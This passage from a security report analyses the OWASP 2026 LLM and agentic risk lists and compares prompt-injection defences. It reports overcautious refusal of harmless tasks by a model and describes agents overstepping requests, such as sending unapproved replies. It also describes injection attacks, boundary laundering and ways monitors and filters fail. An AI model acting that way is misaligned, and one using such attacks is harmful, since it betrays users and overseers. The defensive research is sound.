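Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked near the top on both measures, so its weighted rank would have been about 2, ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have combined something more detailed than ranks, or adjusted the result. Prompt injection may have won the vote by a wide margin, which a rank does not show.

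### The ten entries

The table lists the entries in their official order, with each entry's place in earlier editions. Some entries had different names then. For example, Misinformation was called "Overreliance" in 2023.

| 2026 | Entry | What it covers | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
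| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data that reaches a channel nobody authorized | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | Needless functions, permissions or autonomy that let bad output cause damage | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Compromised models, data or platforms from outside suppliers | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with data that a model learns from or retrieves | 4 | 3 |
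| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, disrupts service or lets someone copy a model | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong or incomplete output that a person or program relies on | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Leaks of system prompts, tool definitions and other text hidden from users | 7 | – |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for a model | 8 | – |
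| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Model output that reaches another program without proper checks | 5 | 2 |

An identifier such as LLM06 is ambiguous without its year, because it refers to Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* adds to the confusion by listing the last seven entries in the wrong order. It puts Unbounded Consumption tenth, although it also reports that the entry rose four places. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* has the official order.

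### Prompt injection (LLM01)

OWASP's definition of prompt injection no longer requires an attacker. The 2023 entry, *LLM01*, described an attacker who manipulates the model through crafted input. In the 2026 edition, an injection occurs when input alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the new definition covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones.

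The 2026 entry calls an injection direct if it comes from the user or someone with the user's access, and indirect if it arrives in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. Read strictly, the definition of indirect injection would exclude one in a supplier's email that the user had already opened, which is presumably not what OWASP intends. In 2023, OWASP used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, but it now treats jailbreaking as one kind of direct injection.

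OWASP's list of channels includes documents, tool results, images, audio, video, stored memory and a model's intermediate reasoning, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem and then reads back. According to Respan, the 2026 edition widened the entry to include instructions hidden in images and audio.

According to OWASP, a shared context window, memory that lasts between sessions, and the ability to act on real systems make injection worse in deployed systems than in a simple chatbot. However, an ordinary chatbot also mixes its text in one context window, so only the other two properties are specific to more elaborate systems.

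OWASP's main advice is to assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and to limit in advance what the model may do and where its output can go. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from the web security company Invicti, quotes the project leaders: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. For the purchasing agent, a developer would suppose that the agent has already obeyed a stranger's email and ask whether it could send the contract outside the company.

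Some commentators see this advice as a change of direction. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity software company, told ReversingLabs that the previous edition still left some hope for a model that would resist manipulation. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recalled that in its early days prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers could largely avoid.

The 2023 entry was more pessimistic than that recollection suggests. OWASP stated that no foolproof prevention existed within the model. It recommended restricting the model's access, treating the model as an untrusted user, and having the user approve privileged operations such as sending or deleting email. The 2026 edition makes containment, an idea already present in the 2023 entry, the central principle of the whole list.

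The 2023 entry also warned that a compromised model can hide or alter information before the user sees it. If the purchasing agent itself presents each draft for approval, the manager could approve one text while the agent sends another. She is better protected if the mail software shows her the exact message and recipient, and sends only what she approved.

### Why are there so few recorded injections?

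The project leaders attribute the low incident count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes them as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". In their view, the public count therefore understates a risk that careful companies already spend money to prevent. The argument is reasonable in principle, because effective defenses can keep the number of incidents low and would still be needed.

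Some evidence supports the explanation. Newer models resist familiar attacks better than older ones, and many companies filter incoming text or limit what their agents can do. If these measures stop most attempts, fewer will cause harm that somebody reports.

But the explanation works better for databases of harm than for databases of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability database records flaws that researchers find, whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, the flaw that exposed data in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has an entry because defenders discovered and reported it. If defenders work harder, the number of recorded flaws could therefore rise, at least for a while.

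Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which also complicates the explanation. Both claims can be true if companies contain the damage when attackers fool a model. However, Dantuluri and Sundi found that several widely used agent frameworks lack basic access controls by default, so companies that rely on the defaults may contain little of that damage.

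Databases may miss many injections. CVE records are better suited to flaws in products such as Copilot than to attacks on an assistant that one company built for its own staff. Victims also can't report leaks they never notice.

OWASP's classifiers may also have sorted some injections by their consequences. If a planted email makes an assistant forward confidential files, the incident could count as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. If the classifiers gave each incident one label and usually chose the label for the result, prompt injection would look rare however many attacks succeeded. Even a well-documented case can get a different label, as when Spain's cybersecurity institute classified EchoLeak as ordinary command injection.

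The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, by the developer emmanuelgjr, avoids this problem by allowing several OWASP labels per incident. It also shows how much a count depends on what is included. The dataset accepts real attacks, disclosed vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and red-team findings, and it has an entry for each attack type in certain automated testing tools. It excludes cases that involve only bias or unfairness. At its release, emmanuelgjr counted 7,725 incidents, close to OWASP's 7,714, but does not say that the two collections are the same.

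OWASP's inclusion of an AI-harm database could have moved misinformation up the list and prompt injection down, because a chatbot that gives a customer false information leaves a visible victim and often a news story, while a successful data theft may leave neither. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents measure what has caused harm. However, the incident records include only harm that somebody noticed and reported.

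The incidents that OWASP could not classify might matter too. There were 7,714 − 6,639 = 1,075 of them, or about 14%. If every classified incident had exactly one label, a category in eleventh place could contain at most

6,639 ÷ 11 ≈ 603

incidents, because ten other categories had at least as many. The unclassified incidents therefore outnumber the largest possible count for prompt injection. There is no reason to think that most of them were injections, but a vague report that an assistant "leaked data" is exactly the kind that would lack the detail needed to identify one.

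Serious attacks may simply have been rare. Google's survey of the web found mostly pranks, self-promotion and crude experiments. Criminals who still make money from ordinary phishing may have had little reason to learn a new method. In that case the low count would be due to a lack of attackers, and would be little evidence of how good the defences are.

Two checks would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could label every incident by its initial cause as well as its result, which would reveal injections filed under other headings. They could also count injections by year. If injections were just as scarce in 2023, before most companies had defences against them, defences could hardly be the main reason for the scarcity.

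Until someone does this, the defence effect is only a plausible hypothesis, so Invicti goes too far in writing that low incident counts mean the defences are working. The argument also makes the top ranking hard to challenge, because a high count would support it and a low one would be credited to good defences. The ranking is still defensible on other grounds, because attackers who could keep trying often succeeded in tests of agents from early 2026, and a single success against an agent with broad access can do serious damage.

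### Excessive agency (LLM03)

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. The 2026 edition keeps that last condition, so the entry still covers both an agent deceived by a stranger and one that makes its own mistake.

OWASP traces the vulnerability to three root causes. The table pairs its examples with versions for the purchasing agent.

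| Root cause | OWASP's example | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool for reading documents can also modify and delete them | Its mail tool can also delete messages |
| Excessive permissions | A tool for reading one user's files connects through an account that can open everyone's | It signs in through a departmental account and can read every buyer's mail |
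| Excessive autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation | It can send a reply that the manager has not approved |

Functionality is what a tool offers the model, whereas permissions are what the tool's account may do in another system. If a developer removes the delete function from a mail tool but leaves its account with the right to delete, another tool that uses the same account might still delete messages. Excess can also build up through neglect, as in OWASP's example of an extension that developers tried, replaced with a better one and forgot to remove.

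The 2025 entry lists eight ways to prevent excessive agency. Three reduce functionality by giving the agent few extensions, removing functions it does not need, and avoiding open-ended tools. An agent that has to write a file, for example, should have a tool that writes files rather than one that can run any command. Two more reduce permissions. An agent that recommends products might need to read a database's product table, but not other tables, and it should not be able to change anything. When an agent acts for a particular user, it should connect as that user, with the minimum access required.

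OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions to limit excessive autonomy. Either the tool or the system that receives the request can enforce this requirement. The remaining measures are to clean inputs and outputs and to apply what security engineers call "complete mediation", in which the receiving systems check every request against a security policy so that the model does not decide what it is allowed to do.

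OWASP distinguishes these measures from others that only limit the damage, such as capping how many emails an agent can send per hour. A limit of ten would stop the purchasing agent from flooding its contacts, but the agent could still leak the contract with one message.

Respan reports that the 2026 edition puts the controls in the application, not in the prompt. Trusted code should hold the credentials and the ability to change anything. A deterministic policy engine, which always gives the same answer to the same request, should recheck the arguments and intent of privileged calls just before they run. Checking the arguments is fairly easy, since software can compare a recipient's address with a list of suppliers. Checking intent requires a reliable record of what the manager asked for, which an agent can lose in a handoff.

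Excessive Agency rose to third because practitioners and the incident data both supported a higher ranking. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Companies now use far more agents, so the number of incidents could grow even if each agent caused fewer. OWASP's corpus has no count of agents or tasks from which to calculate a rate, so the rise does not show that individual agents have become more dangerous.

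Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the entry's high ranking. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it may make it less capable and less secure. He also doubts that people can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when the agent generates that behaviour anew each time. He favours better feedback over more approval steps, so that a system can detect a failure quickly and adapt.

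Feedback suits mistakes that the agent can undo, such as a draft with the wrong price. It helps much less once the agent has sent a contract to an outside address, because detecting the mistake does not bring the contract back. Maccherone's objection is also weaker against removing functions than against approval steps. A purchasing agent that cannot delete mail can still correct its drafts just as well. OWASP's entry concerns agency beyond what the job needs, though people will disagree about how much agency a job needs.

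### The separate list for agents

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Ecosyste.ms dates the release to December 10, at the Black Hat Europe security conference. The 2026 LLM list explicitly separates its scope from that of the agentic list. The LLM list applies while a model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model is an actor that can use tools, keep information between sessions and cause effects in other systems.

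The purchasing agent is clearly an actor under this test, but the line between actors and components is not always clear. Excessive Agency is still on the component list, even though every example in its 2025 entry involves a model that can use tools. OWASP links the entry to the agentic list and advises people to read both. According to Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026 Agent Security Taxonomy*, OWASP's review of incidents from early 2026 classified every incident under both lists.

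In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Mend.io proposes deciding which list applies by asking whether a system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. These questions are more useful than asking whether a product is marketed as an agent. The answers also show how much damage a failure could do.

Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) is the agentic counterpart of prompt injection (LLM01). It covers attacks that redirect an agent's objectives through injected text, deceptive tool results or poisoned data. Its emphasis on objectives makes it narrower than LLM01 in one respect. If a stranger's email changes only the bank account in a draft, the agent is still trying to answer its suppliers, so it is debatable whether its goal has been hijacked.

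Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) covers the credentials and trust that agents inherit from users and from each other. One of its cases is an agent with broad access that delegates a narrow task without reducing the access it passes on. The worker that receives a single supplier's question along with the power to send mail is an example. The entry mainly addresses excessive access, but in a drifting handoff the worker also has too few instructions.

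Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) mainly covers messages that an attacker can intercept, forge or alter, rather than handoffs that lose the user's limits. When the coordinator leaves out the manager's approval rule, the worker still receives a genuine, unaltered message from the right sender. Encryption and digital signatures wouldn't prevent this omission, because they only protect the message the coordinator wrote.

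Cascading Failures (ASI08) covers a fault that grows as it spreads from one agent to others. The original fault can be a model's own error, so the entry applies even without an attacker. It fits what Xu and colleagues found in their deeper supervisor trees, where a limit lost at the first handoff was missing for every agent below. It fits less well when one worker sends one unapproved reply and nothing else goes wrong.

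Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorized scope. This description nearly fits delegation drift, except that the worker is neither malicious nor compromised. It is following its instructions, so a test of its loyalty or integrity would find nothing wrong. Calling the worker rogue would draw attention away from the handoff, where the fault lies.

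Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) better fits the unapproved reply itself. It includes cases where an agent stays within its technical privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. This applies whether the agent misread an ambiguous request or followed an attacker's text.

### Where does drift without an attacker belong?

None of the 20 titles on the two lists contains "delegation drift", "authorization drift" or a similar term. OWASP covers many of drift's causes and effects, but it divides them among entries designed for other purposes. The table matches events from the supplier-email example to the closest entries.

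| Event | Nearest entries | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the agent forward a contract | LLM01, ASI01 | Outside text redirects the agent | Very little |
| A stranger's email puts a false bank account in a draft | LLM01, LLM07 | Outside text changes the draft, and the manager may rely on it | The agent has no more access than drafting requires |
| The agent knows the approval rule but sends a reply anyway | LLM03, ASI02 | The software lets a high-impact action run without confirmation | The agent needs the send tool for replies she has approved |
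| A handoff omits the approval rule, and a worker sends a reply | LLM03, LLM07, ASI03 | Incomplete instructions and an inherited tool lead to the action | Neither list has an entry for losing the user's limit |
| The agent opens the payroll to find out who handled an order | LLM03 | The agent can read more than this task requires | It may need the payroll for other tasks |
| A supplier's honest deadline leads the agent to send early | LLM01 as worded, LLM03 | Input changes the agent's behaviour in an unintended way | Nobody planted the text to deceive the agent |

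Excessive Agency covers the unapproved replies well, because OWASP's remedy of requiring approval would stop them. It covers drift in general less well, because an agent with sensible permissions can still drift. For example, if the agent needs the payroll on Mondays to check expense claims, a reviewer would not remove that access. But if the agent opened the payroll on Tuesday to identify who handled an order, it would exceed what the manager requested.

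Misinformation (LLM07) fits a faulty handoff well. OWASP's definition includes output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading, and credible enough to influence an agent's action. In multi-agent systems, it often appears as a false statement about the state of the work, which a later agent then relies on. For example, a coordinator might tell a worker that the manager has approved the replies when she has not read them. A coordinator that does not mention approval produces incomplete output with the same result.

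OWASP's remedies for misinformation fit delegation drift less well. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they include requiring output to be grounded in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. A worker could apply them by checking the manager's original request before sending anything. But a developer who thinks of misinformation as false facts about the world might never apply them to a short instruction from one agent to another, because the instruction can omit an important limit even when every statement in it is true.

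Mend.io interprets the large number of misinformation incidents as evidence that the most expensive failures have no attacker. OWASP counted incidents, not losses, so its data do not support that conclusion as stated. They do suggest that a security team concerned only with attackers would overlook a substantial share of the recorded incidents. Some of the misinformation incidents may involve drift, but OWASP had no category for it, so the data cannot show how many.

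The broad new definition of prompt injection creates the opposite problem. If a supplier honestly mentions a five o'clock deadline and the agent sends a reply early, the supplier's text has changed the agent's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. This is prompt injection under a literal reading of the definition, but the label would be unhelpful, because a filter for hostile text should find nothing wrong with an honest email. The older definition, which required an attacker, separates the two cases better.

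OWASP might reasonably decline to add an entry for drift. For the 2026 edition, it placed several new kinds of attack under existing headings because it thought thin new categories would fragment the list for no gain. Drift would also be hard to define for compliance checkers, since its boundary depends on each user's request. When users reserve an action for themselves, such as sending, the approval step that OWASP recommends under Excessive Agency already helps.

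The case for a separate entry, or at least a named example, is that a company could limit every tool, authenticate every message between its agents and filter every incoming email, and one agent could still fail to tell another what the user had forbidden. Neither list has an entry on checking whether the user's limits are preserved when agents delegate tasks. A short addition to Excessive Agency could recommend that the software keep the original limits outside the handoffs between agents and check each action against them.

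## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can train the model to resist planted text, filter text before the model reads it, limit what the surrounding software will carry out, or ask a person to approve actions. In most studies, researchers test one defence against attacks they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tests thirteen defences, including its own, against the same attacks. The table gives some of the results for agents running Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The familiar injections use six well-known styles. The long-task attacks, taken from a different benchmark, spread hostile text over many records that the agent encounters one after another.

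| Defence | Where it acts | Ordinary tasks completed | Familiar injections that succeeded | Long-task attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.8% | 15.5% | 82.1% |
| SecAlign | Model training | 48.1% | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| StruQ | Model training | 50.2% | 3.4% | 52.3% |
| Spotlighting | Incoming text | 66.3% | 14.1% | 79.4% |
| DataSentinel | Incoming text | 53.3% | 11.8% | 70.2% |
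| PromptArmor | Incoming text | 56.5% | 1.1% | 65.1% |
| CaMeL | System design | 37.1% | 0.0% | 40.2% |
| ToolFence | System design | 57.5% | 0.0% | 38.3% |

Llama 3.3 is well behind current models, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute figures. The attackers also did not adapt to each defence, so the low figures may make some defences look stronger than they are.

### Training the model to rank instructions

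Some developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The model learns to put the developer's and the user's instructions above text from third parties when they conflict. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses, one that obeys the legitimate instruction and one that obeys the injected one, so that it prefers the first. StruQ is the structured-query method from UC Berkeley.

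Both methods made familiar injections succeed much less often, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell by 10 to 12 percentage points. The drop may be smaller for commercial models, but outsiders can't easily tell because they can't compare the same model with and without the training.

An overly cautious model can also refuse harmless tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks, so it might refuse far less often in a real office.

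Training does little to enforce a limit that the calling agent left out of its handoff. The sub-agent treats the calling agent as its user, so it will follow the incomplete handoff even if it ranks instructions perfectly.

### Filters and detectors

A filter works on the text before the main model acts on it. DataSentinel is a trained detector. PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model to find and remove suspicious passages. Spotlighting marks outside text to show the model where it came from, but removes nothing. Some developers also run classifiers on a model's internal activations.

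These methods are easy to add because they don't require access to the model's weights. PromptArmor did best in the tests by Li and colleagues, cutting the success rate of familiar injections from 15.5% to 1.1% while lowering task completion by about three points. On another model, Qwen3-max, it raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 9.5 seconds. But it stopped few of the long-task attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that PromptArmor does well on familiar injections because its underlying model was trained on similar wording.

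An attack can also succeed by looking like ordinary business correspondence. An email giving a supplier's new bank account can read the same whether or not the account belongs to the supplier, so a filter that checks only the text cannot determine whether a later payment should go there.

Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep looking for the other 5%. Filters can't detect delegation drift, because it involves no planted text.

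### Published defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is the main reason to distrust low attack success rates from fixed tests. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

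Earlier evaluations typically used a fixed list of attacks or a weak automated search that was not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues combined stronger automated search with human attackers and used considerable resources. A success rate of 90% is therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker might do to a valuable target than to what a crude injection on a web page would achieve.

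Later work supports testing against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) presents 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads each reply and changes its approach over several rounds. Counting only the attacker's first turn gave a success rate between 0% and 1%, so a one-shot test would have made the defending models look almost immune.

Newer models resist fixed attacks well. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 injections worked against GPT-5.5, even with no added defence. They warn against treating this as immunity, because participants in a large public competition studied by Dziemian and colleagues successfully attacked every frontier model it covered.

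The same caution applies to the zeros in the ToolFence comparison. CaMeL's zero has better support than a test score alone, because ordinary code enforces its restrictions, and injected instructions can't override that code.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Designers can try to limit the harm an attacker can do by fooling a model. The "lethal trifecta" that Willison saw behind EchoLeak combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with only two of these cannot complete a theft. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, and warns that they can easily create it by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. One tool for the code-hosting service GitHub supplied all three by itself.

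Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third capability because it also includes actions such as deleting files or making a payment.

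Meta's own example is an email assistant, much like the purchasing manager's. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or keep private data away from it, which removes B. Neither helps the manager much, because the agent has to read outsiders' mail and needs the company's files to answer it. The remaining option is to remove C, either by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft before it is sent.

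The rule has a gap when an agent carries memory between sessions. An agent might read a hostile email in one session and save part of it to memory, then work with private data and a tool for sending data in the next. Each session seems to satisfy the rule unless the developer counts stored memory as an untrustworthy input.

Meta states that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent can satisfy it and still drift. Another of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works on production systems with few interruptions. It complies because it reads only vetted data, but it could still delete a database if it misread its task.

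OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the third capability by limiting the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, welcomed it because the limits are deterministic and do not rely on an AI system that an attacker could subvert. Planted text can still reach the model and distort an answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode reduces functionality and is not meant for everyone. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

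Blocking outside communication doesn't work for an agent that has to send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message. The software then has to check which data is going to whom.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading untrusted text. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains the design clearly. For the purchasing manager, it would work roughly as follows.

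1. A planning model receives the manager's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to fetch the week's supplier emails, find out what each supplier wants, look up prices and save a draft reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the emails in variables whose contents the planning model never reads.
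3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. The tags follow the value when the program copies it or combines it with others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy could forbid sending text from a confidential contract to an outside address.

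The attacker's passage reaches only the quarantined model, so it can change a value but cannot add a step to the program. The tags are necessary because the attacker may still be able to misuse an existing step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example without tags in which the quarantined model copies confidential notes into a reply that the program was already going to send. With tags, the same program meets the paper's definition of security however the quarantined model behaves, unless the attacker can see the full contents of refused requests, which may reveal something about the notes.

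Tags also help when the hostile value is an address. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts a recipient from an email, and the address stays marked as untrusted. A policy can then block the agent from sending anything sensitive to that address.

CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to every agent in a team that handled industrial maintenance tasks. Across five models, it lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In the ToolFence comparison, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-max each lost about 23 points on AgentDojo with CaMeL, which took almost 13 times as long per task as an undefended agent. Better models seem to write better plans, so the loss in task completion may keep shrinking.

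Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write its program before any tools had returned results. A supplier's question might lead a human assistant to open an unexpected file, but CaMeL can open that file only if the program already contains a branch for it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an extreme case that this kind of design cannot solve, in which the task's steps are themselves set out in untrusted data. The purchasing agent's job is partly like that, because its steps depend on what suppliers ask.

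Planning blind can also let an agent stray from the request. In some runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the equipment or dates the user had specified, so it returned data for similar equipment or nearby dates. The parent agent's program had no step to check for this substitution and continued with the wrong data.

CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, which may explain why it was less effective against poisoned ones. On Llama 3.3, these attacks still succeeded 14.4% of the time, down from 42.3% without a defence.

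### CaMeL in teams of agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate. Suppose one protected agent reads a supplier's email and a second sends mail. The first agent's program inserts a summary of the email into its message to the second. The second agent's planning model treats that whole message as its user's request, including any instruction that came from the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and demonstrated it with three agents that each ran CaMeL correctly. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, it happens for at least one request in any hierarchy of such agents with an untrusted data source.

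Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on anything a tool returned. The other carries data along with its origin tags, and the receiving planning model cannot read the data.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, averaged over five models. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest models.

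Multi-CaMeL checks where an instruction came from but not whether it is complete, so it treats a coordinator's instruction as fully trusted even if it omits the manager's approval. The tests used no security policies, so they show what the separation achieves by itself.

Hostile data can still affect which of the program's branches runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that the interpreter inherited from CaMeL may miss some indirect influences on a value, a flaw in the current software. In other work on related weaknesses, CaMeLoT adds checks on the program before it runs, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing Python with a simpler language that is easier to verify. These successors are research systems, and there is little public evidence about CaMeL in everyday products.

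### DelegateGuard and grants that can only narrow

CaMeL follows data. Another family of defences follows authority. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, a system from October, attach an explicit grant to each agent:

G = (h, p, L, O, S, d, r)

Here h is the agent that holds the grant, p the purpose, L the kinds of data it may move, O the operations it may perform and S the destinations it may use. The number d limits how many more times the authority can pass down the chain, and r records whether somebody has revoked the grant.

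An agent can give a sub-agent a grant only if the new purpose lies within the old one, the new L, O and S add nothing to the old ones, and d is smaller. A reference monitor checks each proposed action against the grant and checks that every grant further up the chain is still active. So if the manager cancels the task, a worker that resumes an hour later can no longer send anything.

The researchers tested five office workflows, including email triage and code review, with text planted in a document, shared memory or a message from another agent. In the longest test, a small open model could talk to other agents and try again after a refusal. The monitor reduced data leaks from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked runs, and with the monitor on, the agents completed all 45 harmless runs. Each check took one or two millionths of a second.

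All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's legitimate output was a comment that outsiders could read. The monitor checked that the agent was allowed to post there, but not what the comment contained. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor that ignores content has this weakness wherever an attacker can see an approved destination. In a related test, a filter on outgoing content caught every leak but also blocked four out of five legitimate messages.

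Full completion was easier to achieve because the researchers wrote a suitable grant for each workflow in advance, and each workflow had only one legitimate destination. Grants are harder to write for open-ended work. When a model had to guess what later agents would need, the narrowing rules that Xu and colleagues tested blocked up to half of the required calls.

A grant that is too broad is no better. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside destination to the original grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked as before.

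DelegateGuard should help against drift because its monitor's decisions do not depend on why an agent proposes an action. But every attack in the study used planted text, so the results do not measure how much drift DelegateGuard would prevent. Its grants also cannot allow an action only after approval, so the purchasing manager's system would have to leave sending out of the original grant and issue a new grant for each reply she approves.

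### Checking the arguments of a tool call

An attacker can also misuse a permitted tool by changing one detail. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named on a bill, but planted text substitutes another account. The tool and the amount are both correct. ToolFence therefore records where each sensitive value must come from, such as the user's request or a particular file, and code checks the actual value before the call runs.

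This check provided most of the protection in a test that combined planted text with poisoned memory. Attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with the full system and 24.0% without the checks on values. ToolFence also lets a separate model approve a legitimate step that the original rules omitted. Removing that option reduced the share of tasks the agents completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence.

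With Qwen3-max, ToolFence lowered ordinary task completion on AgentDojo by only two points and took 1.6 times as long as an undefended agent. It still failed often in long tasks, where an attacker can make a harmful step look like a normal part of the work. The check on origin also fails if the attacker first persuades the user. In one case, the user's own request said the attacker's account belonged to a new landlord, so the check allowed the payment.

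### What frameworks provide by default

Developers who use common agent frameworks have to add most of these controls themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi set eight requirements and found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them by default, though they note that none of the three is presented as an authorization system. MCP does somewhat better because its rules tie each access token to one server, so a thief can't use it on another. But the rules don't narrow authority at each handoff or record which person it came from.

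No existing standard covers all eight requirements either. Some standards narrow a token's permissions when an agent passes it on, while others tie the token to the program that should be using it. Dantuluri and Sundi combined these methods in a broker of about 160 lines of code that checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 of 8,100 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited an ordinary token. The simulation assumed that somebody had already defined each subtask correctly, which takes the most work in a real company.

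A shared standard could save developers from building this from scratch. In September 2026 OWASP announced that its GenAI Security Project had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is meant to extend the project's guidance to enforcement while an agent is running. The announcement includes no test results, and the standard's value will depend on whether framework developers adopt it and turn it on by default.

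### Human confirmation and approval fatigue

When software can't tell whether an action is authorized, it usually asks the user. In principle this works against both prompt injection and delegation drift, because the user knows what she wanted, but in practice people stop reading the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading them.

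Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the software replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less than real users would, but that is a weaker explanation for the decline within a session.

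Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

There is also some evidence on drift. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work could explain part of the gap.

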